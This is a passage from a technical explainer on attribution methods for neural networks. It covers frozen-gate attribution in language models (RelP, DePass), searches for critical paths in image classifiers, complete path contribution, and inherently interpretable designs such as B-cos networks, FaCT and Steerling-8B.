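Restoring the gate term gives $x_1$ some credit, but the attributions no longer add up exactly. Integrated Gradients keeps the exact sum and credits both features, but it requires a baseline and many gradient computations. Holding the gates fixed gives an exact sum from a single forward pass because this method treats the gate as given.

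### Accounting for the gate

The simplest repair is to report the routing margin next to the contributions. In the hard-switch example, the margin is $x_1$, so the explanation would be that $x_2$ contributed the whole output of 6 on a branch that $x_1$ selected by a margin of 1. If the router is linear, its margin splits exactly into contributions from the features. With several experts, the relevant margin is the difference in score between the lowest-scoring expert that ran and the highest-scoring expert that didn't.

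A margin measures how close the route was to changing, but not how much the change would affect the output. If the second branch were $1.99x_2$, the margin would still be 1, but switching would alter the output by only 0.03. An analyst can measure the effect of switching by running the rejected branch on the same input and taking the difference between the two outputs, which is 9 in the original example. The analyst can then assign this difference to the features that set the margin and list it separately from the contributions. For a soft gate, the separate entry is the gate term of the gradient.

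The most direct fix is to change the input until the route flips and record the new output. This measures an effect, but only for the change the analyst tried. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 would have shown no effect. In a model with many features, several may have to change together before the route flips, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Frozen gates in language models

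Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small feedforward networks called MLPs. Their gates are mostly soft. Attention weights the earlier words, a normalization step divides the signal by its overall size, and many MLPs use the SiLU activation, $z\,\sigma(z)$, which scales a sum by its own sigmoid. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make each operation linear by treating its recorded scaling factor as a constant:

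| Operation | Held constant | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | the size of the signal | division by a constant |
| Attention | the attention weights | a fixed weighted sum |
| SiLU | $\sigma(z)$ | $z$ times a constant |

The forward pass doesn't change. Only the backward pass, which computes the scores, uses the linear version.

Many MLPs also multiply two signals $a$ and $b$ that both come from the input. Input times gradient gives $ab$ to each, so the total is $2ab$ instead of $ab$. Freezing one signal would correct the total but give that signal no credit. The half rule gives each signal $\tfrac12ab$. This even split is a convention and doesn't depend on what the two signals do.

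These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of post hoc methods that pass a score backward from layer to layer while preserving its total. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied them to components inside language models and compared the scores with an intervention called activation patching. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in the output. All the later gates are free to respond. RelP estimates this change as

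$$\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)\cdot\rho$$

where $n$ is the component's activation and $\rho$ is the backward coefficient under the frozen rules. The older method, attribution patching, uses the ordinary gradient in place of $\rho$.

The test used 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to", which the model should continue with the name A. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over the gradient was smaller for attention outputs.

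This result seems surprising at first, because the gradient includes the gate terms that RelP drops, and the gates are free to change in the intervention whose effect both methods estimate. Normalization partly explains it. Doubling the whole input of a normalization step leaves its output almost unchanged, so the input-times-gradient contributions sum to almost zero, however large the output is. With the size of the signal frozen, they sum to the output. More generally, a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing an activation is a large change, so including the local slope of the gates can make an estimate worse. The correlation of 0.956 supports frozen gates as an approximation to this particular intervention, on sentences built from a few templates, but it doesn't show that the gates are unimportant.

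Arora and colleagues used RelP scores to choose the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They set all the other MLP neurons to their average activations and reran the original model with its gates free to change. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. Neurons chosen by Integrated Gradients did less well, even though that method used ten backward passes and RelP used one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also ranks neurons by RelP and then tests the top ones by intervention, at successive stages of training. In both studies, the evidence that the neurons matter comes from the interventions, and the scores are a way to find candidates with little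 compute.

Attribution with frozen rules misses part of what attention does. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a "query" from the current word with "keys" from earlier words, then copies information from the words it has weighted. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stops gradients through the query and key paths. A word that only directs attention to another word therefore gets no credit for doing so, just as $x_1$ got none for choosing the branch.

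### Dividing up a neuron's output

*DePass* freezes the same quantities and works forward through the network. It can split the internal signal into one piece per input token (a word or part of a word). Freezing makes attention and normalization linear, so the recorded attention weights and normalization factors can be applied to each piece separately. At the end, the pieces sum exactly to the score of the predicted word.

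*DePass* keeps each MLP neuron's recorded activation and divides it among the pieces. Suppose that one word adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's sum, another subtracts 1, and the neuron outputs 2. Holding the gate fixed would give 3 to the first word and −1 to the second. *DePass* instead applies a softmax to the 3 and the −1 and uses the results as the words' shares of the 2.

An appendix compares the softmax with two other rules on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", using Llama-2-7b. The last column below gives the relative change in the probability of the correct answer after masking the top-scoring 10% of tokens, and the other columns apply the rules to the invented neuron:

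| Sharing rule | First word | Second word | Change after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.96 | 0.04 | 80.8% |
| Subtract the minimum, divide by the sum | 2 | 0 | 64.8% |
| In proportion | 3 | −1 | 59.4% |

All three rules produce an exact decomposition, so exactness is no reason to prefer one of them. The softmax rule does best on the masking test, even though it gives a small positive share to a word that pushed the neuron's value down. *DePass* acknowledges that the rule began as a heuristic and justifies it by these results.

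The softmax also makes a token's score depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the sentence. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", *DePass* gives "belongs" a score of 1.75 if "Catalonia" counts as two tokens and 1.92 if it counts as one word, although the model's computation is the same in both cases. Under the proportional rule, merging two pieces would add their scores and leave the other scores unchanged.

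*DePass* claims to be faithful because the pieces reconstruct the model's internal signal exactly. Its masking experiments are better evidence, since they rerun the model and let the gates change. On factual prompts and on sentences like those in the RelP test, masking the tokens that *DePass* ranked highest hurt the model more than masking those chosen by Integrated Gradients, input times gradient or attention weights. When the experimenters kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well.

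Another experiment put a false statement before a factual question, which lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. A linear classifier flagged internal signals that looked untruthful. Removing the tokens that carried these signals raised accuracy to 25.7%. Using *DePass* to trace the signals to their source tokens, and removing the same number of those, raised it to 43.1%. Tracing worked better for all six models on this task, but on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, removing the tokens that carried the signals worked better for two of the six. The scores do locate words with large effects, but no theorem about exact sums guarantees that they will.

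### Softening the gates in the backward pass

A hard gate treats a neuron with a sum of 0.01 as fully open and one with −0.01 as fully shut, so a slight change to an image can add or remove whole parts of an explanation. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the forward pass alone and replace the ReLU's gate in the backward pass with

$$\sigma(z/\tau)$$

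The resulting scores are called excitation pullbacks. With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.3, the value in the first version of the paper, a neuron with a sum of 1.5 gets a gate of 0.99, while sums of 0.1 and −0.1 get gates of 0.58 and 0.42. Weakly active neurons therefore contribute less to the scores, and neurons with sums just below zero still contribute.

A later version of the paper justifies the soft gate as an average. If small variations in the image shift a neuron's sum randomly around its recorded value, the neuron is open in some fraction of cases, and the soft gate approximates that fraction. The scores therefore describe a neighbourhood of the input more than the single forward pass, and they no longer sum to the output. Softening the gate doesn't restore the gate term either, because the method never differentiates through the gate.

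The first version also proposed a deeper justification, the path stability hypothesis, which holds that the neurons' on/off patterns largely settle during training and that the finished network encodes them in how strongly each neuron is excited. The strongly excited paths would then mainly determine the decision, and the weakly excited ones would add noise to the gradient. If so, soft gates recover real information about the network that the exact gradient obscures. Satkiewicz and colleagues described the work as preliminary and partly speculative. They also had more trouble getting equally clear images with a newer set of trained weights for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and suspected that the neurons' sums are distributed differently under those weights.

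Much of the evidence is visual. Repeatedly adjusting a photograph along the pullback for "ostrich" makes a recognisable neck, eyes and beak appear within ten steps, whereas following the gradient mostly produces noise. The early version cited the clear structure of its images as support for the idea that pullbacks capture the decision process. But an image that makes sense to people is mainly evidence that an explanation is plausible, and a network may rely on patterns that look like noise.

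The later version adds measurements on 1,000 photographs. For ResNet50, replacing the gradient with the soft pullback lowered infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 and raised the correlation between scores and the effects of altering patches from 0.24 to 0.39. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of altering the image. Across three networks, four ways of using the scores and five measures, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in 7, with 7 inconclusive.

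For one of the three networks, a vision transformer called PVT, Satkiewicz and colleagues fixed the gates without softening them, because they were already soft. The pullback for this network therefore differs from the gradient only in treating the gates as constants. Dropping the gate term in this way improved 13 of the 20 comparisons and worsened 5. It improved every comparison of infidelity, but results were mixed on the measures based on correlation, so whether the gate term is signal or noise depends partly on how one tests the explanation.

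## Searching a trained network for its critical path

Most networks have no router. In an ordinary image classifier, every channel (a feature map that a convolutional layer produces) runs on every image, so there is no choice between channels to record. Researchers have still looked for the "routing path" behind a decision in such networks, usually by searching for a small part of the network that gives the same answer on its own. These methods are post hoc because the search takes place after training, even though the term "routing path" suggests a record of the forward pass. A different search can return a different path for the same forward pass.

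### Distillation guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, introduced an influential method of this kind, distillation guided routing, which they themselves describe as post hoc. They multiply the output of each channel by a number called a control gate. The trained model contains no such gates. For each image, the search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the control gates to minimise

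$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

where $\lambda_k$ holds the gates of layer $k$ and $\Lambda$ holds all of them. The first term is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ between the original class probabilities $p_i$ and those of the gated network, $q_i$. It is smallest when the two agree. The second term is the sum of the gates, which pushes them toward zero, and Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. All gates start at 1. After 30 steps of gradient descent, the method keeps the gates that had the lowest loss without changing the top prediction, and the channels whose gates are above zero form the critical path.

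On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the paths in the VGG-16 classifier contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Two simpler searches, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the prediction changed, kept about 89%. Using only the channels on the paths reduced the share of images for which the correct class was among the top five predictions from 89.99% to 88.54%. The selection rule guarantees that top-1 accuracy stays the same.

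Wang and colleagues also went back to the original network and switched off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels. This lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points. In pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the gates separated side views from anglers holding their catch. A classifier given only the gates could often detect adversarial images, which are altered imperceptibly to cause a mistake.

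The experiment with switched-off channels shows that some channels on the path have large effects, but not that the path as a whole is the one the model used. The search also allows gates of up to 10, so a selected path can reach the right answer with amplified signals that never occurred in the original forward pass.

### Sufficient paths that the model did not use

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a search can go wrong because of dead neurons, which are ReLU neurons that output zero for the given image. A dead neuron passes nothing forward, so it can't have carried the signal that produced the output. But deleting other neurons changes the sums in later layers and can make a dead neuron active.

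An invented network with five neurons shows the problem:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \quad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(u), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(w - v), \quad y = p + q$$

At $x = 2$, the neurons $u$ and $p$ both output 2. The neuron $q$ has a sum of $2 - 4 = -2$, so it outputs 0, and the network outputs 2. The signal went through $u$ and $p$, and keeping only these two neurons gives the same output. Keeping only $w$ and $q$ also gives 2, because removing $v$ raises the sum at $q$ to 2. The two pairs are the same size and both reproduce the output exactly, so a search for the smallest sufficient path could return either one, even though the model used $u$ and $p$.

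Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy pruning algorithm to find irrelevant paths. It estimates each neuron's effect as $|a\,\partial f/\partial a|$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation, removes the neuron with the smallest score above zero, and repeats. Dead neurons score zero, so the algorithm keeps them, and some become active as other neurons are removed. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the algorithm kept 10% of the neurons in VGG-16, and about 69% of those had been dead in the original forward pass.

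Distillation guided routing had the same fault to a lesser degree. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been dead, and the share was higher when the gates started at random values. The loss is the same in both cases, so the method's success depends largely on where the search starts. Khakzar and colleagues think this explains why the original experiments found meaningful paths.

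They also generated images that maximise the class score with only 2% of the neurons available. For a photograph of figs, the greedy and randomly initialised paths produced images resembling noise, while the images from paths whose gates started at 1 retained some information about the photograph.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Their alternative is to score each neuron's contribution to the output and keep the highest-scoring ones. NeuronMCT uses the estimate $|a\,\partial f/\partial a|$ from the greedy algorithm, and NeuronIntGrad applies Integrated Gradients to the neurons, with zero activation as the baseline. Both give dead neurons a score of zero, so these paths exclude dead neurons by definition. That exclusion isn't evidence that the other choices are right.

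Khakzar and colleagues turned the paths into pixel scores. They froze every neuron outside the path at its recorded value and took the gradient of the remaining network, which they call the pathway gradient. Randomising the model's weights changed the scores, as it should. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels changed the output less than removing the pixels scored lowest by Integrated Gradients applied to the input. In ROAR, a test that retrains the network after removing the highest-scoring pixels, the method did about as well as Grad-CAM, and smoothing the scores improved its result. These results directly support the pixel scores, but they support the choice of path only indirectly.

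In the five-neuron network, NeuronMCT correctly selects $u$ and $p$. It gives $v$ a score of zero because $v$ feeds only into a shut gate. But deleting $v$ alone would open $q$ and double the output to 4. The neuron $v$ keeps the other route shut, an effect that attribution with fixed gates also misses. So even when a method finds the right path, the output can depend on neurons that didn't carry the signal.

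### How many sufficient paths there are

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted sufficient subnetworks, which they call circuits, in networks small enough to test exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. In the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209. These circuits had to work on a whole dataset, whereas distillation guided routing requires a path to work on only one image. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

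Similar results exist for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether alternative circuits are just different descriptions of the same mechanism. The circuits it found with different defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable.

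Any sufficient path will work for someone who wants a smaller network that gives the same answer. But explaining why the model gave that answer requires knowing what happened in the forward pass, and sufficiency alone can't establish that.

### Predicting the path with a second network

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, replaced the search for each image with a second network, GEN-CNP, which uses the original model's feature maps to predict which neurons to keep. Its training loss again rewards agreement with the original output and penalises large paths, so it has the same problem of sufficiency. The number of neurons kept can vary between images, and the design encourages images of the same class to share neurons.

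The table below gives results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, on ImageNet. The loss of confidence is an average over images that the path still classified correctly but with less confidence. Overlap is the similarity between the paths of images in the same class.

| Method | Accuracy | Loss of confidence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning | 8.39% | 46.10% | 0.00% |
| NeuronMCT | 89.47% | 92.83% | 18.71% |
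| Distillation guided routing | 97.93% | 51.99% | 19.36% |
| GEN-CNP | 99.18% | 9.71% | 59.96% |

Lin and colleagues could therefore combine the paths of some images in a class and use the result to explain others, which is what they mean by "transferable". But the high overlap may come partly from the second network, which could recognise the class and return a standard path for it. The researchers also shrank the images to 32 pixels and trained AlexNet on the validation images they used for testing. AlexNet's accuracy of 99.93% on these images suggests that it had largely memorised them.

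The first row complicates the earlier critique because the greedy algorithm lost the prediction for most images, and a path that loses the prediction doesn't meet the pruning objective. This result doesn't contradict Khakzar and colleagues' outright, since their experiment used a different network and kept a different number of neurons. The exhaustive counts also support the case against sufficiency without relying on this algorithm.

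### Paths that support a chosen class

Lim and colleagues' pathwise explanations don't have to reproduce the output. Their algorithm works backward from the class scores and calculates how much each hidden unit adds to each class. A softmax turns these amounts into shares, and the algorithm keeps units whose share for the chosen class is above average (above 0.1 for ten classes). A path's width is the maximum number of units per layer, and its depth is the number of layers it covers. The path's linear function then gives the pixel scores.

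Lim and colleagues tested the scores by insertion, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image first, and deletion, which removes them from the original image first. Both measure the area under the curve of the model's performance. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion:

| Network | Measure | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
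| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| | Deletion | 0.215 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.805 |
| | Deletion | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| | Deletion | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.239 |

Input times gradient uses every open unit, so comparing it with the pathwise scores shows the effect of selecting a path. Selecting a path improved insertion scores for all three networks but made deletion scores much worse on CIFAR-10. Shallow paths, which cover only the layers near the output, worked best when they were narrow, because widening them added less significant units. Paths through all the layers could benefit from being wider. High insertion scores are also weak evidence about the path, since *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) obtained the highest scores by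 optimising for insertion directly, without showing what the model had computed on the clean image.

The path also depends on the class the analyst asks about. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a mantis as a prison, apparently because the background looked like bars. The algorithm found one path supporting "mantis" and another supporting "prison" in the same forward pass, so each path shows evidence for one class rather than the full route to the decision.

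### Paths through clusters of activations

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses the word "path" more loosely. Kroeger and Bindschaedler run training images through a trained network and cluster the activations at each of several layers. They then describe a new image by its nearest cluster at each layer, which gives a path such as 2→5→1. The path doesn't identify any neurons or connections, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that it captures statistical correlation, with no guarantee of causation.

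One test of the method used training images with a planted cue, in which cats usually had a red patch and dogs a blue one. Randomising the colours lowered the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, so it had relied on the patches. Of the 4,578 images on one path, 4,576 had a blue patch, and anyone who looked through them would notice the colour. Randomising the colours also lowered the purity of the paths, which measures how far the images on each path belong to a single class, from 0.96 to 0.54. Purity alone wouldn't have exposed the cue, because a network that recognised real cats and dogs would also have pure paths, so the evidence that the network used the colour comes from changing it.

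Kroeger and Bindschaedler define three other measures. Complexity is the number of possible paths. Path agreement is the share of layers at which an altered image stays in the same cluster. Decision-alignment faithfulness is how often a random forest can predict the network's output from the path alone. For a network that classifies hair colour, faithfulness was 71% using the final layer's clusters and 81% using the whole path. Increasing the final layer's clusters from 5 to 15 raised this to about 90%. But that layer produces the class scores, so finer clusters there bring the path closer to being a copy of the output.

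Path agreement can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. At one level of added noise, about a third of the cluster assignments changed while accuracy stayed above 85%, so many images took a different route but kept the same predicted class.

### Adding up every path

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, avoid choosing a single path by giving each one a share of the output. A path here is a chain of neurons with one in each layer. If $A^l$ is the activation of the chain's neuron in layer $l$, the contribution of the path is

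$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This method is Integrated Gradients with the whole gradient replaced by the product of the slopes along one path through the network, so the contributions of all the paths sum exactly to the change in the output. A network with 12 layers of 128 neurons can have about $10^{28}$ paths, so Liu and colleagues devised a search that finds the strongest ones without listing the rest.

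They used the method on a neuron in a digit classifier that was active for images of the digit 3 but added almost nothing to the score for 3. The 16,384 paths from the neuron to the output carried strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. A search for a sufficient path could delete these paths without affecting the output, and so miss much of what the network had computed.

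The contributions still depend on the baseline. In the one-ReLU network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU is inactive at $x = 2$, so NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad give it no credit. With a baseline of $x = 0$, complete path contribution credits the path through the ReLU with the whole change in the output, just as Integrated Gradients credits the input. Both results are consistent with the same forward pass. The ReLU outputs 1 at the baseline and 0 at $x = 2$, and this drop raises the network's output from 0 to 1.

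## Networks whose output is a readable sum of contributions

For every input, the output of a ReLU network without biases is an exact sum of contributions, but people usually can't make sense of those contributions. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) argued that designers should change the network instead of the explanation method. In a B-cos network, a unit gives a large output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training therefore turns the weights toward patterns in the images, and those patterns appear in the contributions.

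### The B-cos transform

An ordinary unit multiplies the length of its weight vector $w$, the length of its input $x$ and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length one, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the weighted sum by extra powers of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The designer chooses the number $B$. With $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears and the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum.

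Suppose a B-cos unit has the weights (1, 0) and receives the input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3, the input has length 5, and the cosine is 0.6. With $B = 2$ the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and with $B = 3$ it is 1.08. A unit with the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, outputs 5 for any $B$. No B-cos unit can output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and input point in the same direction. Because the formula fixes the length of the weight vector, only turning the weights toward the input can raise the output.

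Böhle and colleagues train their classifiers with a loss that rewards a high score for the correct class. The same limit applies in every layer, so the score can reach its maximum only if the units in all layers align with their inputs. They illustrate the effect with a single unit that separates two clusters of points. With $B = 1$, the best weights depend on where the other cluster lies and need not resemble the cluster the unit has to recognise. With a large $B$, the best weights point at that cluster in both example tasks.

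A whole layer multiplies its input $a_j$ by a matrix whose rows the cosines have rescaled, and the layers then collapse into one matrix:

$$\tilde W_j(a_j) = |\cos(a_j, \hat W_j)|^{B-1} \odot \hat W_j$$

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each row is multiplied by its own factor. These factors are soft gates that replace a ReLU's open and shut states. The network is dynamically linear. Each input value's contribution is the value times its entry in the matrix, and the contributions sum to the class score.

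B-cos networks therefore provide the same kind of exact sum as ReLU networks, but add alignment. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, separated the two properties by training small classifiers with values of $B$ from 1 to 2.5. Each neuron passed on the larger of two B-cos outputs, so the network with $B = 1$ was an ordinary piecewise linear network. All the networks had exact sums. As $B$ rose, the matrix rows looked more like the horse or car in the image, and the contributions did better on a localization test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

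Böhle and colleagues draw the matrix as a picture by giving each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and one minus each. This encoding lets them convert weights back into colours and allows even a black pixel to contribute. The pictures include only pixels whose contributions are positive overall, so they show only part of the exact sum. Training also pushes the weights to resemble the input, so a recognisable beak in the picture is a sign that alignment worked, but measuring how much the score depends on the beak still requires an intervention.

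### Zero contributions with large effects

In the example with weights (1, 0) and $B = 2$, the recorded matrix row is (0.6, 0), so the features contribute 1.8 and 0. But setting the second feature to 0 aligns the input with the weights and raises the output from 1.8 to 3, so the second feature was reducing the output by 1.2.

| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
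| Input times gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Loss of output when the feature is set to 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Input times gradient, which lets the cosine vary, also sums exactly to the output. Scaling the input of a B-cos unit by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, because the angle doesn't change. Input times gradient sums to the output for any function with this property. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, because the slope is constant along the line from zero to the input. The unit therefore has two exact decompositions, which give different scores for both features.

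The zero correctly records that the second feature is not part of the weighted sum. That feature affects the output only through the cosine, so holding the cosine at its recorded value hides the effect, just as holding a router fixed hides the effect of the features that set it. The omission matters more here than in a ReLU network, where small input changes leave the gates unchanged and the recorded formula predicts the effect on the output exactly. In a B-cos unit, nearly every input change alters the cosine, which acts as the gate. If the first feature rises from 3 to 3.1, the recorded weight of 0.6 predicts an increase of 0.06, but the output rises by 0.10.

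The example counts against using B-cos contributions to answer what-if questions or to explain why a score wasn't higher, though not against using them to show where the evidence for a class came from. Clutter beside a dog could lower the score for "dog" without appearing in the explanation. B-cos contributions outscore input times gradient and Integrated Gradients in tests on the same networks, but the main test measures where positive contributions fall, so an explanation doesn't do worse for leaving out whatever lowered the class score.

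### Biases, removed and relearned

The contributions sum to the whole score only if the network adds no constants along the way. Most image networks add them, both in their layers and in the normalization steps between layers. Böhle and colleagues measured the effect of these constants in B-cos networks that still had them. In some of the networks, including one with the very common batch normalization, the constants made up most of the difference between the scores of the top two classes, so an explanation based on the inputs alone would have missed most of that difference.

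The convolutional networks therefore have no bias terms. The vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention, keep one source of constants, the learned vectors that encode each patch's position. Part of the score comes from these vectors, so the pixel contributions don't account for all of it.

Some networks learned substitutes for the constants that had been removed. One network gave every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image, then used the object's features to subtract from the wrong classes. The explanations were correct but hard to read, because they highlighted the edge of every photograph. Subtracting the average explanation over all classes made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that training put less pressure on the network to give wrong classes scores far below zero. The contributions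 then concentrated on the object.

### The cost in accuracy and training

The table compares B-cos networks with their ordinary counterparts on ImageNet. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Network | Epochs | B-cos accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNext-50 | 90 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNext-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 |
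| Vision transformer, tiny | 90 | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 90 | 75.1% | −0.7 |

Most convolutional networks and large transformers lose little accuracy in their B-cos versions, but small transformers lose a lot. Much of the loss seems to come from removing the biases. When Böhle and colleagues trained the ordinary networks without biases for 90 epochs, the B-cos versions matched or beat nearly all of them. Böhle and colleagues attribute the larger gap for ConvNext to a training procedure that other researchers had tuned for that design.

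Training a network from scratch takes a lot of compute. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) avoid most of it in *B-cosification* by converting an ordinary pretrained image network into a B-cos network and then fine-tuning it. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to pretrained language models in *B-cos LM*. As with the retrained networks in *NBDT*, the explanation describes the converted network rather than the original one.

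### From pixels to concepts

A B-cos explanation shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not which concepts the network detected there. When a classifier labels a photograph of basketball players "volleyball", the contributions to both the basketball and volleyball scores fall on the players and the ball. *FaCT*, the classifier by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, breaks the score into contributions from concepts as well as from pixels.

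It does this by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's features $F$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry serves as a concept. The dictionary in *FaCT* has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at each position in the image. The steps are

$$U = \text{ReLU}(WF), \qquad \breve F = VU, \qquad \text{score}_c = \sum_k \tilde W_{c,k}(U)\,U_k$$

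where $U$ holds the concept activations and $\breve F$ is an approximate copy of the original features. The last formula leaves out the sum over image positions. The later layers receive only the copy, so no information can bypass the concepts. Those layers are dynamically linear, and the class score is an exact sum of concept contributions. The layers below are dynamically linear too, and the autoencoder's encoder has no biases, so each concept's activation is in turn an exact sum over pixels.

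The approximate copy is less than 3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the original network. In the basketball photograph, both class scores included contributions from concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs. Each score also included a concept that did not contribute to the other. This breakdown explains the confusion between the two classes better than a heat map does.

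The weights $\tilde W_{c,k}(U)$ depend on all the active concepts, so deleting one concept changes how much the others contribute. The concept with the largest contribution may therefore not have the largest effect, even though the sum is exact. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting concepts in order of contribution and rerunning the later layers. The class score and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradient-based saliency or by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output is due to each component. The contributions thus rank concepts by effect better than these alternatives do, but the test doesn't check whether deleting a concept lowers the score by the amount of its contribution.

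In one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. The ranking still did best when the experimenters protected these concepts from deletion. Concepts that are active for every image have an effect but, like the image edges that stood in for biases, they may do little to explain why an image got one label instead of another.

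The evidence on whether *FaCT*'s concepts are meaningful comes mostly from 38 volunteers, who rated concepts from 1 to 5 for interpretability after seeing the ten images that most activated each one. They rated *FaCT*'s concepts much higher than the individual channels of a B-cos network. Adding the pixel contributions to the images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point, but the published comparison covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without the contributions, and some of these would have scored higher the second time by chance alone. A high rating also means only that people saw a pattern, and they may not have agreed on what it was. In the basketball example, an automatic naming tool labelled the jerseys "jerseys" but the limbs "flexible" and the person in a shirt "rugby".

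### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, also expresses its output as a sum over concepts, but it learns many of them from labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline that labelled more than a trillion words and word pieces of training text with 33,732 named concepts. The model also learns 101,196 initially unnamed concepts of its own. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company interprets these concepts afterward by looking at the words each concept's vector promotes most.

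An ordinary language model ends with an internal signal $h$ and scores each possible word $y$ by multiplying $h$ by that word's vector $W_y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into named concepts, discovered concepts and a residual $\varepsilon$, which is whatever the concepts fail to account for. The score of a word is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

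where $k_i$ and $u_j$ measure how active each concept is, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are the concepts' vectors. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active at each position.

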